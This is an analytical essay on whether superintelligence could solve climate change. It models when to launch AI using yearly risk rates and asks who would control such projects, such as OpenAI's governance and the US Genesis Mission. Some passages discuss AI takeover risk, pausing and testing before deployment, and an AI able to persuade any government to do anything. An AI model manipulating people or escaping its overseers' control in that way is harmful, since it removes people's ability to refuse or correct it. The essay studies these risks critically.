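In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change* (2026), Alex Friedman, a former chief financial officer of the Gates Foundation, argues that most of the problem is political. He imagines that the world spends $15 trillion and switches on a superintelligence in 2035. Its first advice is to decarbonise at once. When asked how, it replies that people have had the plan since the early 2020s, at a price of more than $6 trillion a year, and that it is only repeating their own research. Friedman concludes that technology companies mistake a lack of willpower for a lack of information. He says the United States should adopt a broad carbon tax, return the revenue as dividends, and modernise its grid as China has done with its long-distance power lines.

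Friedman's story is persuasive about remedies that already exist, and Uruguay, whose grid runs almost entirely on renewables, shows that a country can make a lot of progress with them. The story is less persuasive about invention, because its machine only gives advice that people have heard before. A machine that designed a much cheaper way to make steel without coal would reduce the willpower needed to cut emissions. Friedman admits that American politics will make a carbon tax and a new grid difficult, so his plan depends on the willpower he says is missing.

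He also argues that superintelligence could not solve the problem even with fusion or room-temperature superconductors, because warming will by then have passed tipping points after which the changes sustain themselves. But action that comes too late to save an ice sheet can still spare people a great deal of further warming, so his objection is a stronger argument against waiting for superintelligence than against having it.

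Gordon is more open to the technology. He accepts that AI may bring remarkable breakthroughs well before the middle of the century, but doubts that technology will change political relations quickly enough. He compares the promises of Nvidia's Jensen Huang with the work of the economist William Nordhaus, whose 2013 climate model assumed a "backstop technology" that could replace all fossil fuels. In both cases, people can put off expensive action today because they expect richer or cleverer people to deal with the problem later, and the delay happens whether or not the technology arrives. Systemiq's press release on the Stern paper adds that without public policy, the commercial incentive to use AI for such purposes may be weak.

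A superintelligence could overcome the refusal itself by making clean energy so cheap that people would have little to refuse, and nobody would have to give up the right to object. It might also find compromises that human diplomats miss, as Bostrom hopes. That would be welcome if the parties could still say no, but an AI that could persuade any government or electorate to do anything would leave them very little choice. If persuasion failed, its owner could use it to force them. The humans in Friedman's story can go on ignoring his machine because it has no such power. A machine they could not ignore would remove the obstacle he describes, and whoever gave the machine its orders would then decide what to do about the climate.

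## Weighing an earlier start against the risk

If a superintelligence could supply what is still needed to solve climate change, someone would have to decide when to launch it. Waiting would leave people exposed to climate change, war and disease for longer, but launching sooner would give researchers less time to make the machine safe. Philosophers and economists have built simple models of this trade-off. The models can't determine the best date, because nobody knows the values of their inputs, but they do show which inputs matter, and the chance that climate change destroys civilisation matters very little.

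### What waiting does to each kind of danger

State risks build up over time, while step risks come once. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Toby Ord adopted it in *The Precipice* (2020), where he calls step risks "transition risks."

According to EA Forum's online reference entry *State vs. step risk*, people have a reason to end a state risk as soon as they can, but no general reason to hurry or delay taking a step risk. Launching advanced AI in 2040 is safer than launching it in 2030 only if people use the ten years well.

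*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) classes climate change, nuclear war and asteroid strikes as state risks, and engineered pandemics as a step risk because most of that danger would arrive with new biotechnology. An AI that worked as its advocates hope would end or reduce all of these dangers, but it would add a large step risk of its own.

### When another year of waiting pays

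Let *h* be the yearly chance that something other than AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent ruin. Let *r*(*T*) be the chance that an AI launched *T* years from now causes one. Assume, generously to the AI, that a successful launch ends all the other dangers at once. Humanity then comes through if it survives the wait and the launch also goes well. The chance of surviving *T* years at a steady yearly rate *h* is e^(−*hT*), so the chance of both is:

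e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *r*(*T*))

Waiting one more year shrinks the first factor by a fraction *h*, a loss of about *h*(1 − *r*), but safety work during that year lowers *r*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a year's work cuts *r* by more than *h*(1 − *r*). Damon Binder set out this model in 2021, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the same condition to the pacing of AI companies.

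Suppose *r* is 10%, Ord's estimate of the existential risk from AI this century. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Ord puts the existential risk from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 per century, or 1 in 100,000 per year. So *h* is 0.00001 and *h*(1 − *r*) is 0.000009. A year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the AI risk by more than about 0.0009 percentage points, so it would be enough for researchers to reduce the risk from 10% to 9.999% in that year.

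Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is much higher, about 1 in 30 per century. Spreading that risk evenly over the years raises the bar to about 0.03 percentage points. This is a rough assumption, because the risk would jump when the technology arrives, whenever that is. Ord also gives 1 in 30 for unforeseen dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made ones. Together with engineered pandemics, these come to about 8% per century.

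| What people face while they wait | Yearly rate | Cut in AI risk that justifies a year's delay, if the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from climate change (Ord) | 0.00001 | 0.0009 points |
| Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics (Ord) | 0.00033 | 0.03 points |
| Pandemics plus Ord's unforeseen and other man-made dangers | 0.0009 | 0.08 points |
| Death from any cause, for people now alive (Bostrom) | 0.025 | 2.2 points |

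Ord's numbers are informed judgements about events that have never happened, so nobody can check them against a record. He wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Those who call climate change an existential risk, as Hattiangadi and colleagues do, would presumably give a higher figure for climate than his. Estimates for AI also vary. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites two expert surveys that gave 18% and 5%.

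However, the conclusion about climate change holds even if the estimates are far off. If Ord's figure were a hundred times too low, so that climate change had a 1 in 10 chance of ending civilisation this century, the bar would still be only 0.09 points a year. The 2022 paper's guess is that alignment research lowers the AI risk by about one point a year. That guess is very uncertain, but waiting would still be justified if it were ten times too high.

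The same paper takes a less firm position on pandemics and other new technologies, because their combined 8% is close to the 10% for AI. But comparing these totals is misleading, because the decision depends on how much danger a year of waiting adds and how much it removes. A risk of 8% over a century averages less than a tenth of a percentage point per year. Hurrying would make more sense if people expected a particular dangerous technology within a few years and the AI could arrive before it.

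The rule also determines how long to wait. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk every year, a planner who starts with a 10% AI risk and worries only about climate change would wait about 66 years, until the AI risk had fallen to roughly 0.01%. For engineered pandemics, the wait would be about 33 years. Both figures assume the planner cares only about whether humanity survives, and would let a great many people die of old age in the meantime.

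Clean energy takes years to build, so even a successful launch would not remove the whole hazard at once, which lowers the climate figure further. Severe warming could raise the figure by making nations less willing to cooperate, or desperate enough to try anything, which would make the AI launch itself more dangerous. This indirect effect is probably a better climate argument for urgency than the direct one, but it is a reason to cut emissions urgently.

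A decision-maker may also use a different *h*. Suppose a government sees a 1% yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war and cares mainly about that. It would launch at a 10% risk unless waiting cut that risk by 0.9 percentage points a year, which is a thousand times the threshold for climate change. Who controls the project therefore affects how much risk everyone else faces.

### Bostrom's sum for people now alive

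Bostrom's answer favours moving much faster because he counts years of life for people who already exist. In his simplest model, people today have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, a person could expect to live about 1,400 years.

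If launching now has a chance *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

This figure compares launching immediately with never launching, so it is not an argument against waiting ten years for a safer system. It also measures only the average number of years lived. Bostrom notes that the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. On that reading, the calculation gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anybody would vote for the second plan. Bostrom has told critics online that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, and his later models add some of what the simple one leaves out.

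The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would drop to 33%. It also changes when people discount the future, meaning they care less about a year of life the further away it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, most of those 1,400 years count for almost nothing, and Bostrom's formulas give a threshold of 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the threshold rises to 72%.

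Risk aversion lowers the threshold. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, because the first decades of extra life are worth more to them than the last. With a moderate value for risk aversion, which Bostrom takes from health economics, the threshold falls from 72% to about 61%. These figures are all still alarmingly high, and they depend on the assumption that superintelligence would bring very long or much better lives.

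### Why ageing matters more than the climate

When waiting is an option, Bostrom's model produces a rule much like Binder's, but with ordinary death in place of extinction. A person with an average of 40 years left has a 1 in 40, or 2.5%, chance of dying each year. If the AI risk is 10%, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by about 2.2 percentage points. This threshold is about 2,400 times the one for climate change.

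If a year of safety research lowers the AI risk from 10% to 9%, someone who wants humanity to survive should wait, but someone who wants living people to have as many years as possible should launch the project.

In Bostrom's basic model, the case for an early launch depends heavily on deaths from ageing and disease. If safety work cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, the model favours launching at once when that risk is below about 19%. But if ordinary medicine had already brought everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and the only extra danger left was climate change, at the level of risk Ord estimates, it would be best to wait until the AI risk was below about 0.01%.

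Climate change also kills people without ending civilisation, and those deaths count as a reason to start earlier. But Bostrom cites 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, or 62 million a year. Even if climate change caused a million of those, it would account for less than 2% of the reason to hurry. Anyone who uses his paper to argue for building superintelligence to save the climate is therefore relying mainly on a cure for ageing.

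Bostrom accepts that better medicine would weaken the case for haste. He imagines people becoming confident that, even without AGI, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Specialised AI might help achieve that slowdown. Waiting 50 years to launch AGI could then lead to no more lost lives than waiting less than ten years would today. He adds that even people who had stopped dying might want to launch fairly soon if life afterwards would be much better, but that isn't an argument about the climate either.

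People also differ in how long they can wait. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time left, so Bostrom thinks they should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should move faster. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has good reason to prefer a later launch.

### Reaching AGI and then pausing

Bostrom's practical advice, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is more moderate than one might expect from the 97% figure. He recommends moving quickly until AGI exists, then being ready to pause before deploying it at scale. He reasons that safety research probably works best once researchers can study the real system. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over.

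He expects safety progress to be very rapid for weeks or months after AGI becomes available, fast for perhaps another year, and then slower as the easier problems run out. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. A longer wait is worthwhile only when the initial risk is high and safety progress is neither so fast that the wait is unnecessary nor so slow that it achieves little.

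In a further model, he lets researchers test the system during the pause. The chance that it fails each test equals its current risk of catastrophe, and the decision-maker updates on the result. The best plan is then to launch fairly soon after repeated passes and to keep working after failures. The tests can pick out a terrible system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The plan is also useless if the people in charge won't postpone a launch when the tests go badly.

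Gan shows that much depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. His model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It includes a risk for every month an AI is in use and a risk for each gain in capability from moving to a stronger one. Slowing down therefore carries its own risk, because existing AIs run for longer.

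In the scenario he works out, the developer first puts all its computing power into safety. Computing power keeps growing, so the developer can later repeat the normal development schedule with a smaller share of it and leave more for safety. Every milestone arrives at most a year late. The risk of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

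A gain that large would justify the delay even by Bostrom's mortality calculation. But the 75% is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the plan needs safety research to reach a minimum productivity. Below that, the developer can't both keep the danger under the agreed limit and meet the deadline. Advocates of speed and delay may agree on all the values involved and disagree only about this number.

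### Future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes almost all of the omissions in Bostrom's models. He finds it striking that a philosopher who helped found the study of humanity's long-term future counts only people alive today. If future generations count, extinction would destroy far more than the remaining years of eight billion people, and even a small reduction in the risk can justify a long delay. Bostrom reached that conclusion in 2003 and cites it in a footnote.

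He answers that he is examining one moral view at a time. He leaves the interests of possible future people for later work and warns that the paper's models don't support any particular policy by themselves. In reply to critics online, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He also pointed out that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

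People do make some sacrifices for those who come after them. Rules for nuclear waste cover centuries to come, and much of climate policy exists to protect people who are not yet born. This is a problem for anyone who wants advanced AI sooner for the climate's sake. If future people count, climate change matters a great deal, but so does extinction, and the case for haste largely fails. That case is stronger if only living people count, but then much of the reason for worrying about the climate is gone.

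Häggström also doubts that living people want what is good for them according to the models. He writes that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 would be worth a life of 1,000 years, would not answer 95% or even 1%, but would find the question absurd. Bostrom discusses people's concern for others and concludes that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents would wait for the sake of their grandchildren and grandchildren would hurry for the sake of their grandparents. But this covers only concern for people alive now. It leaves out anyone who simply wants humanity to continue, or who doesn't want to live for a millennium.

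The objection most relevant to control is about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He complains that the paper does not mention consent at all. An advocate of speed can reply that waiting also imposes a decision on people, including those who will die before a cure arrives. That is a fair point about the burden of delay, but it hardly entitles a company to decide for everyone, even if the gamble is good on average.

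### What the growth models change

Economists have asked how much existential risk a rise in living standards would justify. This matters for the climate argument because cheap clean energy would mostly make people richer, or keep them from getting poorer, and would do much less to lengthen their lives.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Society should use the AI until another year of growth is no longer worth that risk. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. That ratio rises as people grow richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With these numbers, society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches ten.

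How long people would use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Under one standard assumption, logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. People would use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value somewhat faster, they would stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all under either assumption.

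*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise finds that a planner with more than logarithmic risk aversion tolerates very little existential risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow. But Jones finds that large risks can become worth taking if AI also makes people live longer, because extra years do not lose their value as quickly as extra goods. So the economists' models, like the mortality sum, support the conclusion that most of the case for a large gamble comes from longer life.

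In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) challenge the rule on different grounds. They argue that halting technological progress is also risky, because the dangerous technologies that already exist would remain dangerous for ever. If each level of technology has its own yearly risk, and the world must pass through all of them to reach safety, moving faster means spending less time at each. Richer societies are also willing to pay more for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the idea that pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

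In the worked example, the yearly risk is 0.1% and civilisation has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. Launching an AI to make that jump would lower the chance of survival overall if the launch carried a risk of more than about 1.1%.

Their result is also about speeding up all technologies together, whereas a crash project to build superintelligence moves one ahead of the rest. For step risks, they find that the effect of speed is ambiguous. If each new invention carries a fixed danger however quickly it arrives, speed doesn't change the total risk. They also assume that governments respond sensibly to danger, and they admit that bad policy could reverse the benefit. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero. This is a good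 argument against permanently stopping technological progress, but a much weaker argument for launching superintelligence this decade.

### Adding control to the sum

None of these calculations includes the worry about who would control the AI. Bostrom mentions that the people behind a successful launch might gain disproportionate profits and glory, and that who launches the AI may be connected with when it is launched, but he places such questions outside the scope of his paper. The survival rule also leaves them out, because it counts every launch that doesn't end in catastrophe as a complete success.

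A simple extension brings them in. Let *c* be the chance that a successful launch leaves a small group in charge, and let *v* be the worth of that outcome compared with shared control, which counts as 1. A success is then worth 1 with probability 1 − *c* and *v* with probability *c*. The average is 1 − *c*(1 − *v*), and the whole sum becomes:

e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *r*) × (1 − *c*(1 − *v*))

As an illustration only, suppose an immediate launch has *r* = 10% and *c* = 23% (the 23% is explained later, with the question of how far control could reach). If rule by a small group is worth half as much as shared control, the value of launching falls from 0.90 to about 0.80, roughly the same drop as if the risk of AI catastrophe doubled from 10% to 20%.

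| Worth of small-group control (*v*) | Value of launching | Equivalent AI risk with no worry about control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (as good as shared control) | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 12% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 0.69 | 31% |
| −1 (much worse than extinction) | 0.49 | 51% |

Nobody can measure *v*. Someone who trusts the project's leaders will put it near 1, or above 1 if they expect a wise few to govern better than quarrelling nations, while someone who expects permanent servitude may put it below zero.

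Accounting for who controls the AI makes less difference to the choice between launching now and never launching if success would bring 1,400 years of life. With *v* = 0.5, Bostrom's threshold stays close to 97%. Control makes much more difference to the timing, because *c* can change while people wait. Delay might lower *c* by giving rivals time to catch up and legislators time to write rules, but it might also raise *c*, for instance if a pause pushed the work into a secret military programme.

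Small changes in *c* easily outweigh the climate term. With the same illustrative numbers, if a year's delay raises *c* from 23% to 24%, safety work must cut the AI risk by about half a percentage point that year to compensate. If delay lowers *c*, a fall of less than 0.002 points offsets a year of existential risk from climate change. Even in the mortality calculation, a fall of about 4.3 points would offset a year's delay with no improvement in the safety of the AI.

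Safety and shared control can also conflict. Suppose one closely guarded project would halve the AI risk to 5% but raise *c* to 40%. With *v* = 0.5, the value of launching falls from 0.80 to 0.76, so the guarded project is the worse choice. With *v* = 0.9, it rises from 0.88 to 0.91. The two options are equal when *v* is about 0.71, and whether *v* is above or below that depends largely on who would be in the small group.

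## Who would control the project and what they want

If a small group controlled advanced AI, how much everyone else would lose would depend on who was in the group. Advocates of a project often identify who would control it by naming an organisation and quoting its mission, but that organisation may need money from a second organisation and permission from a third to buy chips. It may also be unable to stop the work once it has begun.

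### How to trace control

Five questions help to find out who is really in charge. Corporate charters, funding agreements and government orders answer most of them.

1. Who holds the votes? The people who can appoint and dismiss the managers matter more than the people who own the most shares.
2. Who supplies the money and the computing power? A supplier that the project cannot replace has influence even without a vote.
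3. Who can grant or refuse access? This covers both access to the finished system and access to the chips it runs on.
4. Who can order a halt? It is important to check what they can stop (training, internal use or release) and who can dismiss them.
5. What happened when the public aim and the owner's interest conflicted?

The answer to the last question is the best evidence because it concerns behaviour. For Google, one answer is that it abandoned its pledge to keep DeepMind's AI out of weapons. A new project may have no such record, which leaves only the other four questions to judge it by.

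A stated mission does not settle these questions, because very different power structures can serve the same goal. A charity, a listed company and a military government could all promise that AI will benefit humanity. When the mission's wording is unclear, the people it is supposed to restrain usually interpret it. The mission restrains them only if someone outside the organisation can enforce it.

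### OpenAI's mission and its owners

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" and says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. The charter does not define "unduly" or name anyone to decide what qualifies.

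OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the two, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI (2025) defended its changes of structure in a letter to California's Attorney General, which called the company's charitable mission its "North Star". The letter said OpenAI was pursuing that mission against intense competition from companies focused on private gain, an argument that could justify almost any structure that raises enough money.

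The Attorneys General of California and Delaware did not accept the separation. Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit under state law, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She answers to the voters of a state with about a million people. She and California's Attorney General still obtained significant concessions. Under the restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, now OpenAI Group. The Group is a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit.

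The Foundation alone appoints the Group's directors, though it held only a minority of the shares when the deal closed. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then held 26%, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. In an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI also accepted that the Group needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission or sell the company.

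Critics of the restructuring explain in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) why this control is weaker than it looks. Shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. More importantly, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the Group's board when the deal closed, and the agreement required only one of them to leave that board within a year. Most of the people who can dismiss the company's directors are therefore company directors themselves.

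An earlier conflict showed that a board can hold the formal votes and still have little control. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board could not run the company without the staff, and Microsoft could afford to hire them.

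#### Money, access and the power to halt

In 2026, OpenAI secured commitments of $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, mainly from Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. SoftBank has now invested a total of $64.6 billion and owns 13%, according to Newtalk's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026). If the $852 billion includes the new money, and neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought new shares, dilution would have reduced their stakes to roughly 22% and 23%. The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not shrink with its stake, but the Group increasingly depends on investors who expect a return.

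Microsoft is also a major supplier to OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended in September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. At that rate, Microsoft would receive $40 billion a year from OpenAI, whose own annualised revenue EconoTimes puts at about $50 billion. OpenAI also spends investors' money, so the $40 billion doesn't necessarily all come from its sales. Still, the figures show that each company would find it very hard to lose the other.

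Microsoft also has privileged access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, including AGI models once an independent panel has verified them, according to Fortune (2025). In return, it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order a halt to a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the Group's board. When the Group's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests. However, the California agreement mentions halting *releases*, and a company can also use a model internally, for research or to advise its managers, without releasing it. Internal use matters most for concentration of control. The committee also oversees safety practices in model development, but Not For Private Gain notes that a document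 OpenAI has not published sets out the committee's full powers.

#### When the mission and the money conflicted

OpenAI had previously reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's rights, so OpenAI could build AGI and decide, for humanity's sake, not to sell it. The restructuring ended that arrangement. Not For Private Gain calls the change "a poignant loss" but recognises that the old rule would have been hard to combine with selling shares to the public. The need for capital outweighed the mission on this issue, but the mission was better protected on control of safety decisions, because two public officials had the legal power to insist on it.

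The Foundation has mixed incentives. It will receive extra shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make the company worth at least $5 trillion, based on its valuation of about $500 billion in October 2025. Taylor (2025), the chairman of the board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company's success will pay for the Foundation's philanthropy. Members of the Foundation's board decide whether to halt a release, and the critics worry that the extra shares will make the Foundation favour speed when caution would be better.

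EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and that its grants that year came to about $41 million, or one dollar for about every $4,000 in assets. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation received its stake only in October and cannot spend shares. It has pledged $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI. Climate change, which Altman has promised superintelligence will fix, is not one of the two areas.

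In its newest set of principles, which BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* dates to April 26, 2026, OpenAI promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few" and wants democratic processes, not just AI laboratories, to make the key decisions. This is clearer than the charter, but it gives no outsider a vote. In June, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, with the timing undecided (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). In a long post published alongside the announcement, Altman argued against letting a handful of companies or governments control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026).

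Nobody controls OpenAI alone. Eight directors hold the formal power, Microsoft and the large investors can make some choices very expensive, and two state officials can take the directors to court. That is more of a check than most companies face, but the people the mission is meant to benefit have a say only through those two officials.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme that uses AI to speed up science. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). The Department of Energy is to build a platform that combines its supercomputers with federal scientific data, then use it to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. The priority fields include nuclear fission and fusion, critical materials, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department hopes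 to double the productivity of American research, according to *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025).

Cheap fusion would help enormously with climate change, and the order promises to tackle "the most challenging problems of this century", but it never uses the word "climate". Trump describes a "race for global technology dominance", compares the effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and lists "energy dominance" and "global strategic leadership" among its goals. Hendrix (2025) points out in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* that the administration had already called scientific data a "national strategic asset" in its AI Action Plan. Unlike OpenAI, the government does not claim to act for all of humanity. The order tells officials to look for opportunities to work with other countries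 "to the extent appropriate", but it does not promise to share the results.

The Secretary of Energy runs the mission and may delegate its daily operation to a political appointee. The president's science adviser leads it overall and keeps it in line with "national objectives". Each year, the Secretary revises the list of scientific challenges to reflect the administration's priorities. Congress controls the budget and could refuse to fund the mission, and this president or a later one could revoke the order. The order gives nobody a right to enforce its terms against the government in court.

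Private partners supply much of what the government lacks. In December 2025, the US Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The order requires strict vetting of outside users and rules on who will own inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. The ownership rules will matter a great deal to other countries because they determine whether a new reactor design becomes a public good, a licensed product or a secret.

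By December 2026, all of the order's first deadlines had passed. The department was supposed to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge by August 21, and the first yearly report was due by November 24. The report must cover scientific advances, prototypes and partnerships, but the Secretary submits it to the president, and the order does not require anyone to publish it. The platform could still be producing useful science, but the programme is difficult for people outside the government to assess because it reports mainly to its owner.

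The Genesis Mission is also a much milder project than a race to superintelligence. Scientific models for fusion and materials give their owner limited power, and voters can replace the people in charge. The mission would become more worrying if the department relied on its partners' most capable general models, because the same few companies would then be involved in both public and private efforts to build advanced AI.

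### Computing power as a strategic asset

Governments also influence projects they do not run, mainly by controlling chips. The United States restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. To close this gap, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, a bill that would have allowed the government to extend export controls to the remote use of chips.

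Restrictions on chips also affect harmless projects. A Chinese company that wanted to use AI to design batteries would need the same chips as a laboratory building frontier models, or might rent from the same data centres. The American government has reasons to accept this, since the chips could also serve the Chinese military, but the restrictions show that a government puts global benefit second when it sees computing power as a source of national strength.

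The European Union is trying to avoid being subject to such decisions. The European Commission has a vice-president whose title includes "tech sovereignty". In February 2025, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, or "gigafactories". Under its *AI Continent Action Plan*, published that April, the Commission aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

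Sovereignty here means being able to keep using AI even when another government or company wants that use to stop. This is a more defensive aim than dominance, and more independent suppliers would make it harder for any one of them to control everyone else. But each new supplier also adds a competitor to the race, which leaves everyone less time to be careful. A government that could cut off a climate project's chips has a say in the project even if it didn't sign the agreement, so it helps to identify that government when judging the project.

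### Amodei on democracies and AI companies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written more openly than most heads of frontier developers about who should hold this power. In "Machines of Loving Grace", he favours a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, expand quickly, and slow its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support.

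Under this plan, the coalition would share AI's benefits in exchange for cooperation. If AI produced the cheap carbon removal that Amodei hopes for, the coalition would have a reason to offer it first to the countries that cooperated. That might persuade many governments to join, and it might even work out well, but it is very different from a project whose only purpose is to stabilise the climate, since emissions from countries outside the coalition warm the planet just as much as those from members.

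Amodei (2026) is more worried in his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and thinks it "deeply unclear" whether our political systems are mature enough for such power. Among those who might use it to seize control, the Chinese Communist Party concerns him most. He also includes democratic governments, which might use AI to get around the checks on their power because they would no longer need the cooperation of many soldiers or officials. He therefore wants democracies to have strong AI for their defence but not to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens.

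Amodei then names AI companies themselves as a danger, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say. The companies own or control large data centres and understand the models better than anyone else, and some are in daily contact with many millions of people whom they could influence. Making this argument against his own industry counts in his favour. The argument also weakens his earlier plan, because a coalition that expands quickly would have to rely on those same companies.

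The case for a democratic lead is still serious. If somebody is going to be ahead, most people would prefer a government they can vote out. But only the leading country's citizens can do that. People in Kenya or Brazil would live with decisions made by somebody else's government, and a democracy that used AI to escape its own checks would no longer be the kind of government the argument favours. In the sum from the last section, a democratic leader deserves a higher *v* than a dictatorship, but how much higher depends on whether its checks survive.

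### The mission as a way to gather money and power

Some critics think the promise to save the world is a way to gain control. *The Politics of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that talk of an inevitable superintelligence serves the people who build AI, because it makes them look like the only ones qualified to manage the technology and draws attention away from the harm their systems do now. In *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao (2025) compares AI companies to colonial empires, which took land and labour while claiming to bring progress to everyone. She argues that OpenAI's mission attracts talented people, helps raise money and weaken resistance, and is vague enough for its leaders to reinterpret as needed.

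Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024), in *The TESCREAL bundle*, trace the goal of AGI to a group of ideologies that they connect with twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that AGI's supporters use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to avoid accountability while power becomes more centralised. They would prefer researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which they think are easier to make safe. Bhaskar Mitra (who works for Microsoft), Cramer and Gurevich (2024), in *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access*, add that once even a responsible company has concentrated power, it becomes a target for autocratic governments, which could take it over or pressure it.

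These arguments can be right even if no one is lying. A founder may sincerely want to cure disease and fix the climate, and the promise will still help to raise money and excuse the company's growth. OpenAI's letter to California fits Hao's account well, since it presents each step towards becoming an ordinary company as a way to serve the mission. A judge should therefore be suspicious when a project responds to every difficulty by asking for more money and more control.

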